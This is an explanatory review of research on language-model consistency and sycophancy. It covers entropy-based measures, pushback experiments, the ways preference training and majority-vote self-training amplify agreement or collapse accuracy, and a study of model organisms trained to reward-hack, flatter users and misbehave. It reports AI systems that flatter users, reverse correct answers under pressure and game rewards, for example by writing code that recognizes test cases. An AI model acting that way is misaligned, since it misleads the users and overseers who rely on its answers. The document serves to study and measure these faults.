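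The table compares several models with the target. The last column is the collision ratio, which Skobelev and colleagues use to check whether a model's answers vary by the right amount. It is the chance that two of the model's answers match, divided by the chance that two people's answers match.

| Model's answers | Entropy (nats) | Divergence from target (nats) | Collision ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
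| 55 / 20 / 15 / 10 | 1.17 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 100 / 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 2.67 |
| 0 / 0 / 0 / 100 | 0 | 2.30 | 2.67 |
| 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 | 1.39 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| 10 / 15 / 20 / 55 | 1.17 | 0.78 | 1.00 |

The two models that always give one answer have the same entropy, but one gives the majority's answer and the other gives the smallest minority's. The model in the last row has exactly the same entropy as the target, yet it is further from the target than the model that always gives the majority's answer. Having the same entropy as the target is necessary for matching it, but not sufficient.

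Real models' answers can vary too little or too much. Skobelev, Fithian and Han compared four small models with human answers to three large surveys. Three of the four had typical collision ratios of 1.6 to 2.9, where a ratio above 1 means less variety than in the human answers. On programming problems, where they compared the structure of solutions, the ratios ran from 0.74 to 1.64. The models with ratios below 1 varied more than human programmers did, so greater consistency would have brought them closer to the human level of variety. Fine-tuning on enough human data moved the ratios toward 1 from both above and below.

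Raising the temperature is a cruder remedy, because it can't change which answer is most likely. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) tested a very small model, Llama 3.2 1B, on opinion surveys. On one question, 53.8% of people called more education spending a top priority, 34.0% called it an important but lesser one, 8.2% called it a low priority, and 3.9% opposed it. Jo measured how far the model's probabilities would have to move along such scales to match the public's answers. The average distance was 0.22 at first and 0.17 with the best single temperature. Fine-tuning on survey results reduced it to 0.13 on new questions.

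Matching public opinion is not always the right goal. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of models, each pair made up of the same model before and after preference training. In games with several rounds, such as bargaining, the earlier version predicted people's choices better in 213 of 235 comparisons. The trained version usually did better on one-shot games and simple lotteries. Shapira and colleagues suggest that training moves models toward behavior people approve of, whereas players in long games bluff and retaliate. A model that simulates people should reproduce the bluffing, but one that advises them doesn't need to. An adviser could also give the same balanced answer every time, covering all four policies on inequality, so that its consistency wouldn't hide any of the views.

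Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, propose that developers specify a "pluralism target", a distribution of perspectives for questions on which several deserve consideration. Training would then maximize reward while keeping the model's answers close to that distribution. Someone would still have to decide which questions need a target and what share each perspective should get.

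Dierking and colleagues also found a less visible problem with one-sided training. They trained three models toward one side of cultural disagreements, such as individualism against collectivism, using everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers. The models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions. With further training, they increasingly chose it even when the instructions explicitly asked for the other side. In most of these failures, the model also could not recognize which answer matched the requested view. Training the models only to recognize the two sides restored much of their ability to choose the other side when asked, while their default answers stayed mostly the same.

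## How can a model flatter its users and still look consistent?

Repeated sampling keeps the prompt fixed, including anything the user has said about their own beliefs, so a model that always sides with the user will take the same side in every sample and look consistent. The flattery shows only when someone changes the stated belief and compares the answers.

### Splitting the spread in two

Suppose a user asks whether detox teas remove toxins from the body. The model outputs "no" in all 20 samples when the question is neutral, and "yes" in all 20 when the user adds that they believe the answer is yes. The answers to each prompt have an entropy of zero. Pooling the 40 answers gives 20 of each and an entropy of $\ln 2 = 0.693$ nats.

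Graham and colleagues divide this total into two parts, much as Scherrer and colleagues did for different wordings of moral scenarios. With $G$ for the position an answer takes and $V$ for the framing of the prompt,

$$H(G) = I(G;V) + H(G \mid V)$$

$H(G \mid V)$ is the average entropy within a framing. The remainder, $I(G;V)$, is the spread between framings, which appears only when the answers are pooled. The table applies the formula to several imaginary models, with 20 samples per framing.

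| Model | "Yes" when asked neutrally | "Yes" when the user believes yes | Total (nats) | Between framings | Within framings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sides with the user | 0 | 20 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Answers at random | 10 | 10 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Leans toward the user | 2 | 12 | 0.647 | 0.148 | 0.499 |
| Always says no | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always says yes | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An evaluator who sampled only the neutral prompt would give the model that sides with the user the same perfect score as the one that always says no. The between-framing part of the measure differs between them, but the model that always says yes still scores zero on it despite being wrong every time. The measure also doesn't depend on the direction of the switch, so a contrarian model that changed from yes to no when told the user's belief would also score 0.693.

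Graham and colleagues tried this on 20 short factual questions. They asked each question in three versions, one neutral and two with an added cue that should not affect the answer. In the detox question, the user either sold the product or had no stake in it. In a roulette question, the user asserted either that black was due after eight reds or that it wasn't. The researchers sampled each version 20 times, and a judge model sorted each question's 60 answers without seeing the cues.

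The 16 frontier models tested rarely changed position. Each took the same position in all 60 answers on at least 17 of the 20 questions, and half did so on all 20. Their average total spread stayed below 0.08 nats. Two models that the researchers had fine-tuned on narrow bad habits, writing insecure code and gaming performance metrics, averaged 0.54 and 0.64 nats, and neither kept to one position on any question. Most of their spread was between answers to the same framing, so they were more erratic than sycophantic.

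This is good news about the frontier models, but the test was easy. Most of the questions had well-known answers, and only some of the cues expressed the user's beliefs. Others were about whether the user was rude or had a premium account.

### Does a unanimous answer survive pushback?

If a model gives the same answer 100 times, it might seem unlikely to abandon that answer when a user suggests another. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, tested this with seven models and about 3,200 multiple-choice questions on medicine, economics and business. The test had three steps:

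1. The model answered each question, which had ten options, 100 times at temperature 1. The entropy of its choices measured its uncertainty. (To save money, the researchers sampled GPT-5.4 only 50 times, on 300 questions per subject.)
2. The researchers cut the question to four options, the right answer and three wrong ones, and the model chose one.
3. They suggested another wrong option in neutral words and asked the model to keep its answer or switch.

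Because the suggestion was always wrong, every switch ended on a wrong answer. The table shows how often models switched.

| Model and subject | All questions | No uncertainty | Some uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B, diagnosis | 52.3% | 48.9% | 67.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B, diagnosis | 41.0% | 39.9% | 53.2% |
| GPT-5.4, diagnosis | 17.1% | 16.6% | 18.1% |
| GPT-5.4, business | 20.4% | 13.9% | 29.9% |
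| Llama 3.3 70B, economics | 9.9% | 7.0% | 77.2% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, business | 4.7% | 4.9% | 4.6% |

In 27 of the 28 combinations of model and subject, models switched answers less often on questions they had answered unanimously (zero entropy). But in diagnosis, Qwen still switched on almost half of those questions. Judging by its rates, unanimous questions made up about four fifths of the set and produced about three quarters of its switches. Even for Llama on economics, where uncertainty made the most difference, about two thirds of the switches came from unanimous questions. Olmo was often uncertain but rarely switched, while Gemma was nearly always certain and switched on two fifths of the diagnosis questions.

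Guo and colleagues call switching at zero entropy "pure sycophancy", which may be too strong. They had no control in which the model reconsidered its answer without a suggestion. A model might also treat a new option as evidence that its first answer was wrong.

In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) asked eleven frontier models for verdicts on 240 short moral scenarios, 21 times each. They then replayed one of the model's own answers followed by a line of pushback. As a control, they ran the same conversation without that line, so any difference in how often the model reversed itself came from the pushback.

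When the user expressed a fairly confident opposing opinion, Claude Sonnet 5 reversed its verdict 25.5 percentage points more often than in the control. The effect was 91.7 points on the ten scenarios where its earlier answers had been most divided, and 17.5 points where all 21 earlier answers had agreed. In one scenario, the narrator pours water on an open wound to clean it. Sonnet 5 called this acceptable all 21 times, then called it wrong after the user disagreed.

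In the three models that opposing opinions moved most, about half of the total effect came from scenarios where the model's answers had been unanimous, because there were so many of them. More samples might have shown some variation in these scenarios, since 21 matching answers are compatible with a minority answer that appears up to 13% of the time. By contrast, opposing opinions did not move Claude Opus 5 even on scenarios where its own answers were divided. The spread of a model's answers to the neutral question therefore helps predict which answers it is likely to change, but is a poor guide to how readily it gives way in general.

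### When giving way is reasonable

Psychologists distinguish between people who go along with others to keep the peace and people who do so because the others may know better. Guo and colleagues apply this distinction to models. A model that is unsure about a rare disease has good reason to take a doctor's suggestion seriously, so some conformity reflects reasonable doubt rather than flattery. They suggest that an assistant for physicians should be open to correction, while one for patients should change its answers less readily. In their tests, models generally went along with a suggestion more often when it was plausible or came from an expert.

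When a question has an answer key, we can check whether a changed answer is an improvement. Huang and Zhang also gave some of the models arithmetic problems. After an opposing opinion, Claude Sonnet 4.6 abandoned wrong answers far more often than right ones, a gap of 51 points. Under most kinds of polite pushback, it also showed its calculations in 70% to 91% of replies, compared with 15% in the control, and those replies usually settled on the correct answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones, by 16.5 points, and mostly without showing any work. A score that only counts changed answers would miss this difference between the models.

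Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, tried to separate sycophancy from reasonable updating without an answer key. They asked models for the probability of an outcome, such as how a negotiation would end. The prompt included either no opinion, a named third person's belief that the outcome would happen, or the same belief attributed to the user. The shift caused by the third person's opinion measures how much weight the model gives to anyone's view. Any further shift when the user holds the belief must come from it being the user's. The table gives average shifts in log odds.

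| Model | Shift for a third person's opinion | Further shift for the user's |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

A shift of 0.62 would move a probability of 50% to 65%, and a shift of 0.08 would move it to 52%. GPT-4o mini responded mostly to there being an opinion, whoever held it, whereas Llama responded only when the opinion was the user's. A test that compared the user's opinion with no opinion would have made the two models look much more similar, with total shifts of 0.40 and 0.55.

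BASIL also checks whether a model's final probability follows from its other estimates. For an outcome $X$ and a piece of evidence $E$, Bayes' rule gives

$$P^*(X \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid X)\,P(X)}{P(E \mid X)\,P(X) + P(E \mid \neg X)\,(1 - P(X))}$$

The researchers ask the model for every quantity on the right and compare the probability these imply with the one it gives directly. Suppose a model puts $P(X)$ at 0.4, $P(E \mid X)$ at 0.6 and $P(E \mid \neg X)$ at 0.3, which together imply 0.57. If it gives 0.50 when the user offers no opinion and 0.60 when the user believes $X$, the user's opinion has reduced its error. If it gives 0.65 when the user offers no opinion, the same 0.10 increase makes the error larger.

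The results followed this pattern, with the user's opinion generally increasing the error where models had already overshot and reducing it where they had undershot. This follows almost directly from the arithmetic, and Atwell and colleagues don't count the reductions as better reasoning. With all cases combined, the changes in error were small and went in both directions. Because every number in the test comes from the model, a model with a badly mistaken view of how likely $X$ is can still pass.

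### How training can produce steady agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when preference training makes a model agree more with false beliefs. The preference-training formula multiplies the probability of an answer with reward $r$ by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescales, so a small $\beta$ means strong training. Let $p$ be the probability that the starting model agrees with a user's false belief. Let $m_1$ be the average multiplier for answers that agree and $m_0$ the average for answers that correct the user. The probability of agreement after training is

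$$p' = \frac{p\,m_1}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

and subtracting $p$ gives the change:

$$p' - p = \frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

Agreement increases exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. If training is weak, this happens when answers that agree with the user have a higher average reward than answers that correct the user. If training is strong, a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can make $m_1$ larger, even when correcting answers have the higher average.

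The factor $p(1-p)$ is the variance of the starting model's answers. When the model is already certain, this variance is close to zero and training has almost nothing to amplify. But strong training can still reverse the answer unless the starting model is almost completely certain. Suppose it agrees with the false belief only 1% of the time, every agreeing answer scores one point higher than every correction, and $\beta$ is 0.1. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and the trained model agrees 99.6% of the time. Its entropy on this prompt falls from 0.056 to 0.029 nats, so the model looks slightly more consistent even though its answer has reversed. An evaluator who took 20 samples before training would have had an 82% chance of seeing no agreement.

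Raters compare answers, and the reward model learns from their preferences to favor agreement with the user. This depends on how strongly they prefer agreeing answers to correcting ones, averaged in log odds, so a few strong preferences for a correction can outweigh many mild preferences for agreement. The reward model can learn to reward agreement even if raters favor neither side of a dispute, because data in which they prefer "yes" for users who believe yes and "no" for users who believe no look perfectly balanced.

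Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's reply. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on 30% to 40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on the prompts where the scores favored agreement and less sycophantic on the rest. Preference training can therefore reduce sycophancy on most questions while increasing it on a large minority.

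In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) tested whether this kind of training detectably changes a model's confidence. He trained Qwen3-8B to agree with planted wrong answers, with a bonus for confident language, then measured its calibration, or how closely its confidence matched its accuracy, on 1,000 exam questions. The average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.097 to 0.103, a difference well within chance (p = 0.38).

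Despite the paper's title, this is largely a null result, and the test was weak. Sahoo notes that the model resisted the training. Before training, it had corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled prompts. The exam questions also didn't include a user's opinion, so a model that had learned to agree with users would have no opinion to agree with, and its confidence could stay the same however sycophantic it had become.

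### How sycophantic are current models?

The most direct recent measurements of movement between framings come from Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*. They wrote 32 prompts about each of 349 claims, varying how strongly the user seemed to believe the claim while trying to add no new evidence. Judge models estimated the probability of the claim that each prompt expressed, $v$, and the probability that each reply expressed, $c$. For every claim, the researchers fitted a line,

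$$\ln\frac{c}{1-c} = a + b \ln\frac{v}{1-v}$$

and the Pander Score is the average slope $b$ times 100. A score of 0 means that the user's apparent belief makes no difference. At a score of 28, a user who moves from 50% to 90% confidence would pull a model from 50% to about 65%. At 70, the model would reach 82%.

| Model (August 2026) | Conversation | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 19 |
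| Muse Spark 1.1 | 5 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 18 |
| Grok 4.6 | 14 | 34 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 16 | 65 |
| GLM-5.2 | 28 | 70 |

All 18 models in the study scored higher when users assigned a task than when they asked a question. In one example, a user wanted a sign with an exaggerated health statistic. Grok 4.6 repeated the number and endorsed it, while Claude Fable 5 wrote the sign with a corrected figure. Accepting a premise is often fine, such as when a user wants talking points for a debate, so Botas and colleagues counted only instructions where an accurate answer clearly mattered.

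These scores look worse than Graham and colleagues' results partly because they measure degrees of support. A model that moves from "very unlikely" to "possible" has shifted a lot in log odds, but a judge sorting answers into incompatible positions might put both answers in one group. The exact scores also depend on the judges. One of the two gave every model an instruction score 6 to 34 points higher than the other did, although the rankings hardly changed.

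Other tests count complete reversals. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) reports how often 17 models reversed, from 5.3% of topics for Gemini 3 Flash to 55.7% for Mistral 7B, a much older and smaller model. More capable models generally reversed less often.

Which model is most sycophantic depends on the kind of pressure users apply, so a single score isn't enough to rank models. When Huang and Zhang had users state the opposite verdict, GPT-5 mini moved by 38.1 points and Claude Haiku 4.5 by 13.1. When users only questioned the answer hesitantly, GPT-5 mini moved by 4.7 points and Haiku by 21.7. Across ten models, rankings under the two kinds of pressure were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.01.

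### Praise for everyone

Comparing answers across framings can catch a model that changes its answer to please the user, but not one that pleases everybody with the same answer. Suppose ten people each submit a business plan, five of them good and five hopeless, and a model calls every plan brilliant in all 20 samples, whether the author sounds proud or doubtful, and even if the user says that a rival wrote the plan. The spread is zero both within and between framings. To measure the flattery, someone who knows how good the plans are has to compare their quality with the praise.

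*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tests for this kind of flattery in ten-turn conversations. One of its rules is that praise and blame must match the evidence, whether or not the model changes its position. In the paper's running example, a team lead suspects that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. A model could correctly maintain throughout that nobody has shown intent and still break the rule by calling the team lead's complaint proof of exceptional leadership.

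The test separately scores whether the model acknowledges the user's feelings, because a model can also avoid flattery by being cold. The eight models tested tended either to give in as the conversation went on or to become dismissive when told to put accuracy first. A low Pander Score is similarly ambiguous because, as Botas and colleagues point out, a rigid model could earn one while also ignoring good evidence.

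Everyday advice seems to contain both kinds of flattery. In an experiment with 1,500 people and 30 economic decisions, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, recorded which way each person was leaning before they consulted a chatbot. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the person's leaning than against it. Comparing users with opposite leanings would expose this slant. The chatbot was also more flattering than critical on average in all 30 tasks, and the comparison would miss praise given to both sides. When they sent standard opening messages to 102 other models, the average model was about as sycophantic as their chatbot, and newer models were no worse than older ones.

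The advice brought the decisions of people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, although 82% of 249 researchers surveyed had predicted that it would push them further apart. This apparently happened because the chatbot's replies still contained useful information and people partly discounted the flattery. A version instructed to be more sycophantic brought people together less.

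## What happens when a model is trained to agree with itself?

Consistency training rewards a model for giving consistent answers across repeated samples, framings or answer formats, without using outside labels. It is attractive mainly because people don't have to check answers by hand, which is slow and may be impossible on hard problems. On math problems, it often raises accuracy for a while and then destroys it. In models with deliberately planted faults, it tended to reduce some faults but make sycophancy worse.

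### Rewarding the most common answer

The simplest method uses a majority vote in place of an answer key:

1. The model answers a question several times, for example 16.
2. A program finds the most common final answer.
3. Every sample that gives this answer earns a reward of 1, and every other sample earns 0.
4. The training algorithm makes the rewarded samples more likely, and the cycle repeats with the updated model.

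The average reward on a question is the share of its samples that give the most common answer, so this training directly maximizes a standard measure of consistency without checking any answer against a reference.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out where the loop leads. The objective is the same as in preference training, except that the KL penalty, with weight $\beta$, now keeps the model close to its state at the start of each round. If the majority answer has probability $p$, a round that reached its optimum would change this to

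$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + (1-p)}$$

Each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and a model gives one wrong answer 40% of the time, the right answer 35% and another wrong answer 25%.

| Rounds | Favorite (wrong) | Right answer | Other wrong answer | Answer entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 35% | 25% | 1.08 |
| 1 | 64% | 21% | 15% | 0.89 |
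| 2 | 83% | 10% | 7% | 0.57 |
| 3 | 93% | 4% | 3% | 0.30 |
| 4 | 97% | 2% | 1% | 0.14 |

Accuracy falls from 35% to 2% as the model becomes almost perfectly consistent. If the model's most common answer had been correct, the same four rounds of training would have raised accuracy from 40% to 97%.

He and colleagues prove that the probability of the model's most common answer converges to 1 if that answer stays the most common throughout training and every update makes it more likely. Real updates move only part of the way to each round's optimum, which slows convergence but doesn't change the limit. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about the end result of majority-vote training.

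A common training algorithm, GRPO, adds to the pressure on minority answers. It subtracts the group's average reward from each sample's reward and divides by the standard deviation. With a modal share of $M$, the samples in the majority and the minority therefore get these weights:

$$A_{\text{majority}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-M}{M}}, \qquad A_{\text{minority}} = -\sqrt{\frac{M}{1-M}}$$

When the samples are evenly split, the weights are 1 and −1. When 15 of 16 samples agree, the weights are 0.26 for each of those and −3.9 for the one that dissents, so the algorithm pushes hardest against the last dissenting answer, even if it is the only correct one. *JURY-RL* (2026) identifies this as a cause of entropy collapse under majority-vote rewards.

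### Agreement keeps rising after accuracy falls

He et al. trained the small model Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 math problems, once with rewards based on majority vote and once with rewards based on the true answers. At first the two runs did about equally well on competition problems, with the majority-vote run sometimes ahead. Then the majority-vote reward kept rising while that run's accuracy on the test problems fell. Its rewards also matched those the true answers would have given less and less often.

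The researchers tried many settings, and nearly all of them led to the same collapse. The most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 training steps. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports a similarly sharp decline in three Qwen models, and *From the Inside Out* (2026) calls the problem "consistency reward hacking". Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing what the score is supposed to measure.

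Models varied widely in how soon they collapsed. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B collapsed by step 40. A small Qwen model that had already been trained on another model's written reasoning still received accurate rewards more than 80% of the time throughout the run.

Unexpectedly, training was also less stable with more data. It was stable on 32 or 128 problems but collapsed on 512 or more. He and colleagues suspect that with few problems the model memorizes answers without changing much else. When they trained the model on 32 problems for which its majority answer was almost always wrong, it settled on wrong answers to those problems but got better at other competition problems.

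### A model that answered zero to everything

The convergence result predicts that the model will settle on the answer it initially gave most often to each question. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) got a different result when they trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions with majority-vote rewards. Its test scores rose temporarily, then collapsed after 500 steps. By step 846, the model gave 0 as its final answer to every question and received the full reward because all its samples agreed.

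The paper prints two of these answers. In one, the model correctly works out that a solution needs 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gives 0 as its final answer. In the other, it derives the right formula for the top speed of a wheel and again answers 0.

Zero was probably not the model's first choice for a question that calls for a formula. The proof treats each question separately, but a model uses the same weights for every question, and it can easily agree with itself by giving an answer that doesn't depend on the question.

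At first, only a Qwen model with extra math training improved under majority-vote rewards in these experiments. Llama 3.2 3B, which had failed, improved when Rahman and colleagues started from its base version and fine-tuned it on worked reasoning before applying the rewards. Fine-tuning on solutions without the reasoning did not help. Majority voting apparently works best for models that already reason fairly well about the subject.

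### Chance can pick the winner

The proof also assumes that the most common answer never changes. When two answers start out nearly tied and each update uses only a few samples, luck can put the runner-up ahead. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, calculate how often this happens. In the simplest case, where training on one answer does not affect the scores of the others, the probability is approximately

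$$P(\text{runner-up wins}) = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\zeta_0}{\bar\sigma\sqrt{\eta}}\right)$$

Here $\zeta_0$ is the initial gap between the scores of the two leading answers, $\eta$ is the effective size of each update, $\bar\sigma$ measures the noise in the votes, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the two answers start tied, each has an even chance of winning. Larger updates improve the runner-up's chance because a few unrepresentative votes count for more. In one simulated question with eight samples per update, the runner-up won 30% of the time.

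In a real model the answers share weights, so Hwang and colleagues also measured how training on each answer would change the others. They then predicted which answer to each question would win, before training three models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on 500 exam questions with ten options each. Their predictions were more accurate than those of a statistical model fitted to the outcomes afterwards. They counted a question as locked in once one option reached a probability of 95%. In the runs they continued for 300 steps, the answer did not change for any of the 1,792 questions that locked in.

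Sharing weights between 64 questions during training reduced the initial favorite's win rate from 83% to 68%.

For one of the models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the top answer was wrong and the second choice was right on 113 of the 500 questions. On questions like these, a few early samples can determine whether the model ends up consistently right or consistently wrong. Two training runs from the same starting model could both become perfectly consistent yet disagree with each other. The experiments used single-letter answers, though, so the formula may not apply to models that write long chains of reasoning.

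### Why wrong votes can still help

In one earlier study, majority-vote training raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority answers on MATH-500, a set of math problems, from 66.4% to 85.2%. If training only made the model give its existing majority answers more often, their accuracy would not have improved. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains the improvement by looking at whole batches of questions instead of single ones.

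Each training step combines the gradients of many questions. A question's gradient is the change in the weights that would come from training on that question alone. In the batches Wilson and colleagues measured, a question's own gradient caused less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. A single wrong vote therefore does little damage by itself, but wrong votes on many questions matter if they push the weights in the same direction.

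The length of a sum of $B$ gradients shows why. If they have typical length $s$ and an average cosine of $\rho$ with one another, then

$$\Big\lVert \sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i \Big\rVert^2 = B s^2\,\big(1 + (B-1)\rho\big)$$

If 256 gradients are unrelated, their average cosine $\rho$ is 0 and most of the movement cancels out, so their sum is only 16 times as long as a single gradient. Wilson and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.022 for gradients based on true answers, on questions where the majority was right. That small overlap makes the sum 41 times as long as a single gradient. The errors from wrong votes had almost no overlap, like gradients from a random reward. If 76 of the 256 votes are wrong and each error is as long as a typical gradient, the errors add up to only about 9 gradient lengths.

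Real batches behaved this way. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, but the update based on majority votes still raised expected accuracy on 82% of them. Wilson and colleagues also estimated that the cosine similarity between the average update from majority votes and the average update from true answers was 1, within the margin of error, for all five models they tested.

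The table shows what happened when they corrupted the rewards of a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, in different ways. (An estimate can slightly exceed 1 by chance.)

| Source of rewards | Wrong rewards | Cosine with the true-answer update |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| True answers, some flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| True answers, some flipped according to length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
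| True answers, more flipped according to length | 31.4% | −0.13 |

Random mistakes did not change the direction of training, but the same number of mistakes did great damage when they all followed one rule, which penalized the longest correct answers and rewarded the shortest incorrect ones.

The improvement carried over to problems outside the training data. Qwen3-4B-Base initially had the wrong majority answer on 66 of the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500. After 20 steps of majority-vote training, its majority answer was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as repeated sampling alone would produce. Training on true answers still worked better. Across all of MATH-500, the accuracy of the majority answer from 64 samples rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority-vote training and to 84.5% with true answers. The gap between agreement and accuracy on the training questions grew from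 0.09 to 0.15 during majority-vote training but stayed at 0.09 to 0.10 during training on true answers.

These results are compatible with the collapses. The runs lasted about 20 steps, and the errors accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would. Answering zero to everything is also clearly an error that many questions share. Wilson and colleagues expect majority-vote rewards to fail wherever errors are shared, as with widespread misconceptions. Sycophancy seems likely to be such an error, because a sycophantic model makes the same kind of mistake whatever the user is wrong about.

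### Training models with known faults

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested the effect on alignment directly. The two researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, made 108 model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to show a known fault so that researchers can study it. They used seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and four faults:

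- Reward hacking, such as writing code that recognizes the test cases instead of solving the problem.
- Emergent misalignment, in which narrow training, here on risky financial advice, leads to bad behavior in general.
- Spurious correlation, here judging a restaurant review to be positive because it mentions "ambiance".
- Sycophancy, here confirming a user's wrong answer to a math problem. The models picked this up from about 20 examples in which the user was always right.

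Each organism then generated its own training data for new prompts, was trained on that data, and was tested again for its fault. The researchers compared seven versions of this procedure.

| Method | What the model learns from |
|---|---|
| Self-confidence | The sample it finds most probable, out of three |
| Diverse decoding | The best of three answers from different decoders, as judged by a separate ranking model |
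| Multi-view consistency | Its ordinary answer, but only if this matches its answer in another format |
| Self-refinement | Its own revision of a first draft |
| Self-rewarding | Its answer, together with the score it gives that answer |
| Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) | Its answer to a clean prompt, which it learns to repeat when the prompt contains a misleading cue |
| Activation consistency training (ACT) | Its internal activity on the clean prompt, which it learns to reproduce when the cue is present |

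BCT and ACT might pair a clean prompt asking for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, which is 7, with a version that adds a cue that the user thinks it is 14. BCT trains the model to give similar probabilities to each next token on both prompts. ACT instead reduces the average squared difference between the model's activations on the two prompts, layer by layer.

None of the seven methods combined in the table is a majority vote, and self-refinement and self-rewarding involve agreement only loosely. The results therefore apply to a broad family of methods in which a model learns from its own output.

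| Fault | Average rate before | Runs | Runs in which the fault became less common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | 18.0% | 160 | 72% |
| Reward hacking | 76.1% | 175 | 63% |
| Spurious correlation | 40.3% | 173 | 50% |
| Sycophancy | 77.6% | 174 | 25% |

(The paper's text gives a total of 602 runs, but these counts add up to 682. The smaller figure apparently includes only half of the BCT and ACT runs.)

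If sycophancy were equally likely to rise or fall in each run, the probability of a split this uneven would be less than one in ten billion. That calculation overstates the evidence because it treats the runs as independent, although many share a starting organism. Chance is still an unlikely explanation for such a large imbalance.

The first five methods in the list typically had modest effects. In models of up to 20 billion parameters, they reduced reward hacking by an average of 9.1 percentage points and emergent misalignment by 1.8, and raised sycophancy by 4.2. Individual runs varied widely.

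BCT and ACT had much larger effects. ACT reduced reward hacking by 55 points and raised sycophancy by 19, while BCT reduced reward hacking by 49 and raised sycophancy by 10. Some of this may reflect general damage to the models, since a model that has lost much of its ability may also be worse at gaming a test. In one of the paper's tables, ACT averages 28% and BCT 26% on the MMLU knowledge test, where guessing earns 25%. The other methods average about 52%. However, the paper's tables of general ability do not all agree with one another.

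Results from small models may not predict those from large ones. In the two 70-billion-parameter models, reward hacking rose in all ten runs, by an average of 23 points, and emergent misalignment fell in all ten. Africa and Mani suggest that larger models may carry out reward hacking more coherently, which would make it harder to train away. They treat this as exploratory because there were only ten runs per fault.

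### Does choosing among answers cause the change?

Several of the methods generate a few candidate answers and keep the one with the highest score. Africa and Mani's Proposition 3.2 states when this makes a model's output worse. Let $\eta(s)$ be the probability that an answer with score $s$ is misaligned (this $\eta$ has nothing to do with the update size above):

$$\eta(s) = P(\text{misaligned} \mid \text{score} = s)$$

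If $\eta(s)$ never falls as the score $s$ rises, the highest-scoring of $k$ independent candidates is at least as likely to be misaligned as a random one, and increasing $k$ never lowers this probability. If $\eta(s)$ never rises as $s$ rises, the reverse holds.

Suppose half of all candidates get a high score and half a low one, and that 60% of the high-scoring candidates and 40% of the low-scoring ones are misaligned. A random candidate is misaligned half the time. With three candidates, there is a 7 in 8 chance that at least one has a high score, so the chosen answer is misaligned with probability

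$$\tfrac{7}{8}(0.6) + \tfrac{1}{8}(0.4) = 0.575$$

With 16 candidates, the probability is almost exactly 60%. If both groups were misaligned equally often, choosing by score would make no difference for any number of candidates.

The real curves were close to this last case. In most combinations of method and fault, the misalignment rate varied by less than 10 points between the lowest and highest scores. The proposition then implies that selection should have had little effect, but the models had changed considerably.

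The researchers also varied the number of candidates for Llama 3.1 8B with the reward-hacking fault. Self-rewarding reduced the fault by 22% with one candidate, which leaves nothing to choose from, but did not reduce it with eight. Self-confidence reduced it by 17% with one candidate and by 10% with sixteen.

Africa and Mani concluded that the main cause was a shift in the whole distribution of training material. Text that a model writes under one of these procedures can differ in style and content from its normal output, and training on it changes the model even if nobody selects the better answers. They acknowledge that this is not a complete causal explanation. One puzzle is that self-confidence with a single candidate trains the model on its own ordinary samples, drawn at a slightly low temperature, so the shift should be small.

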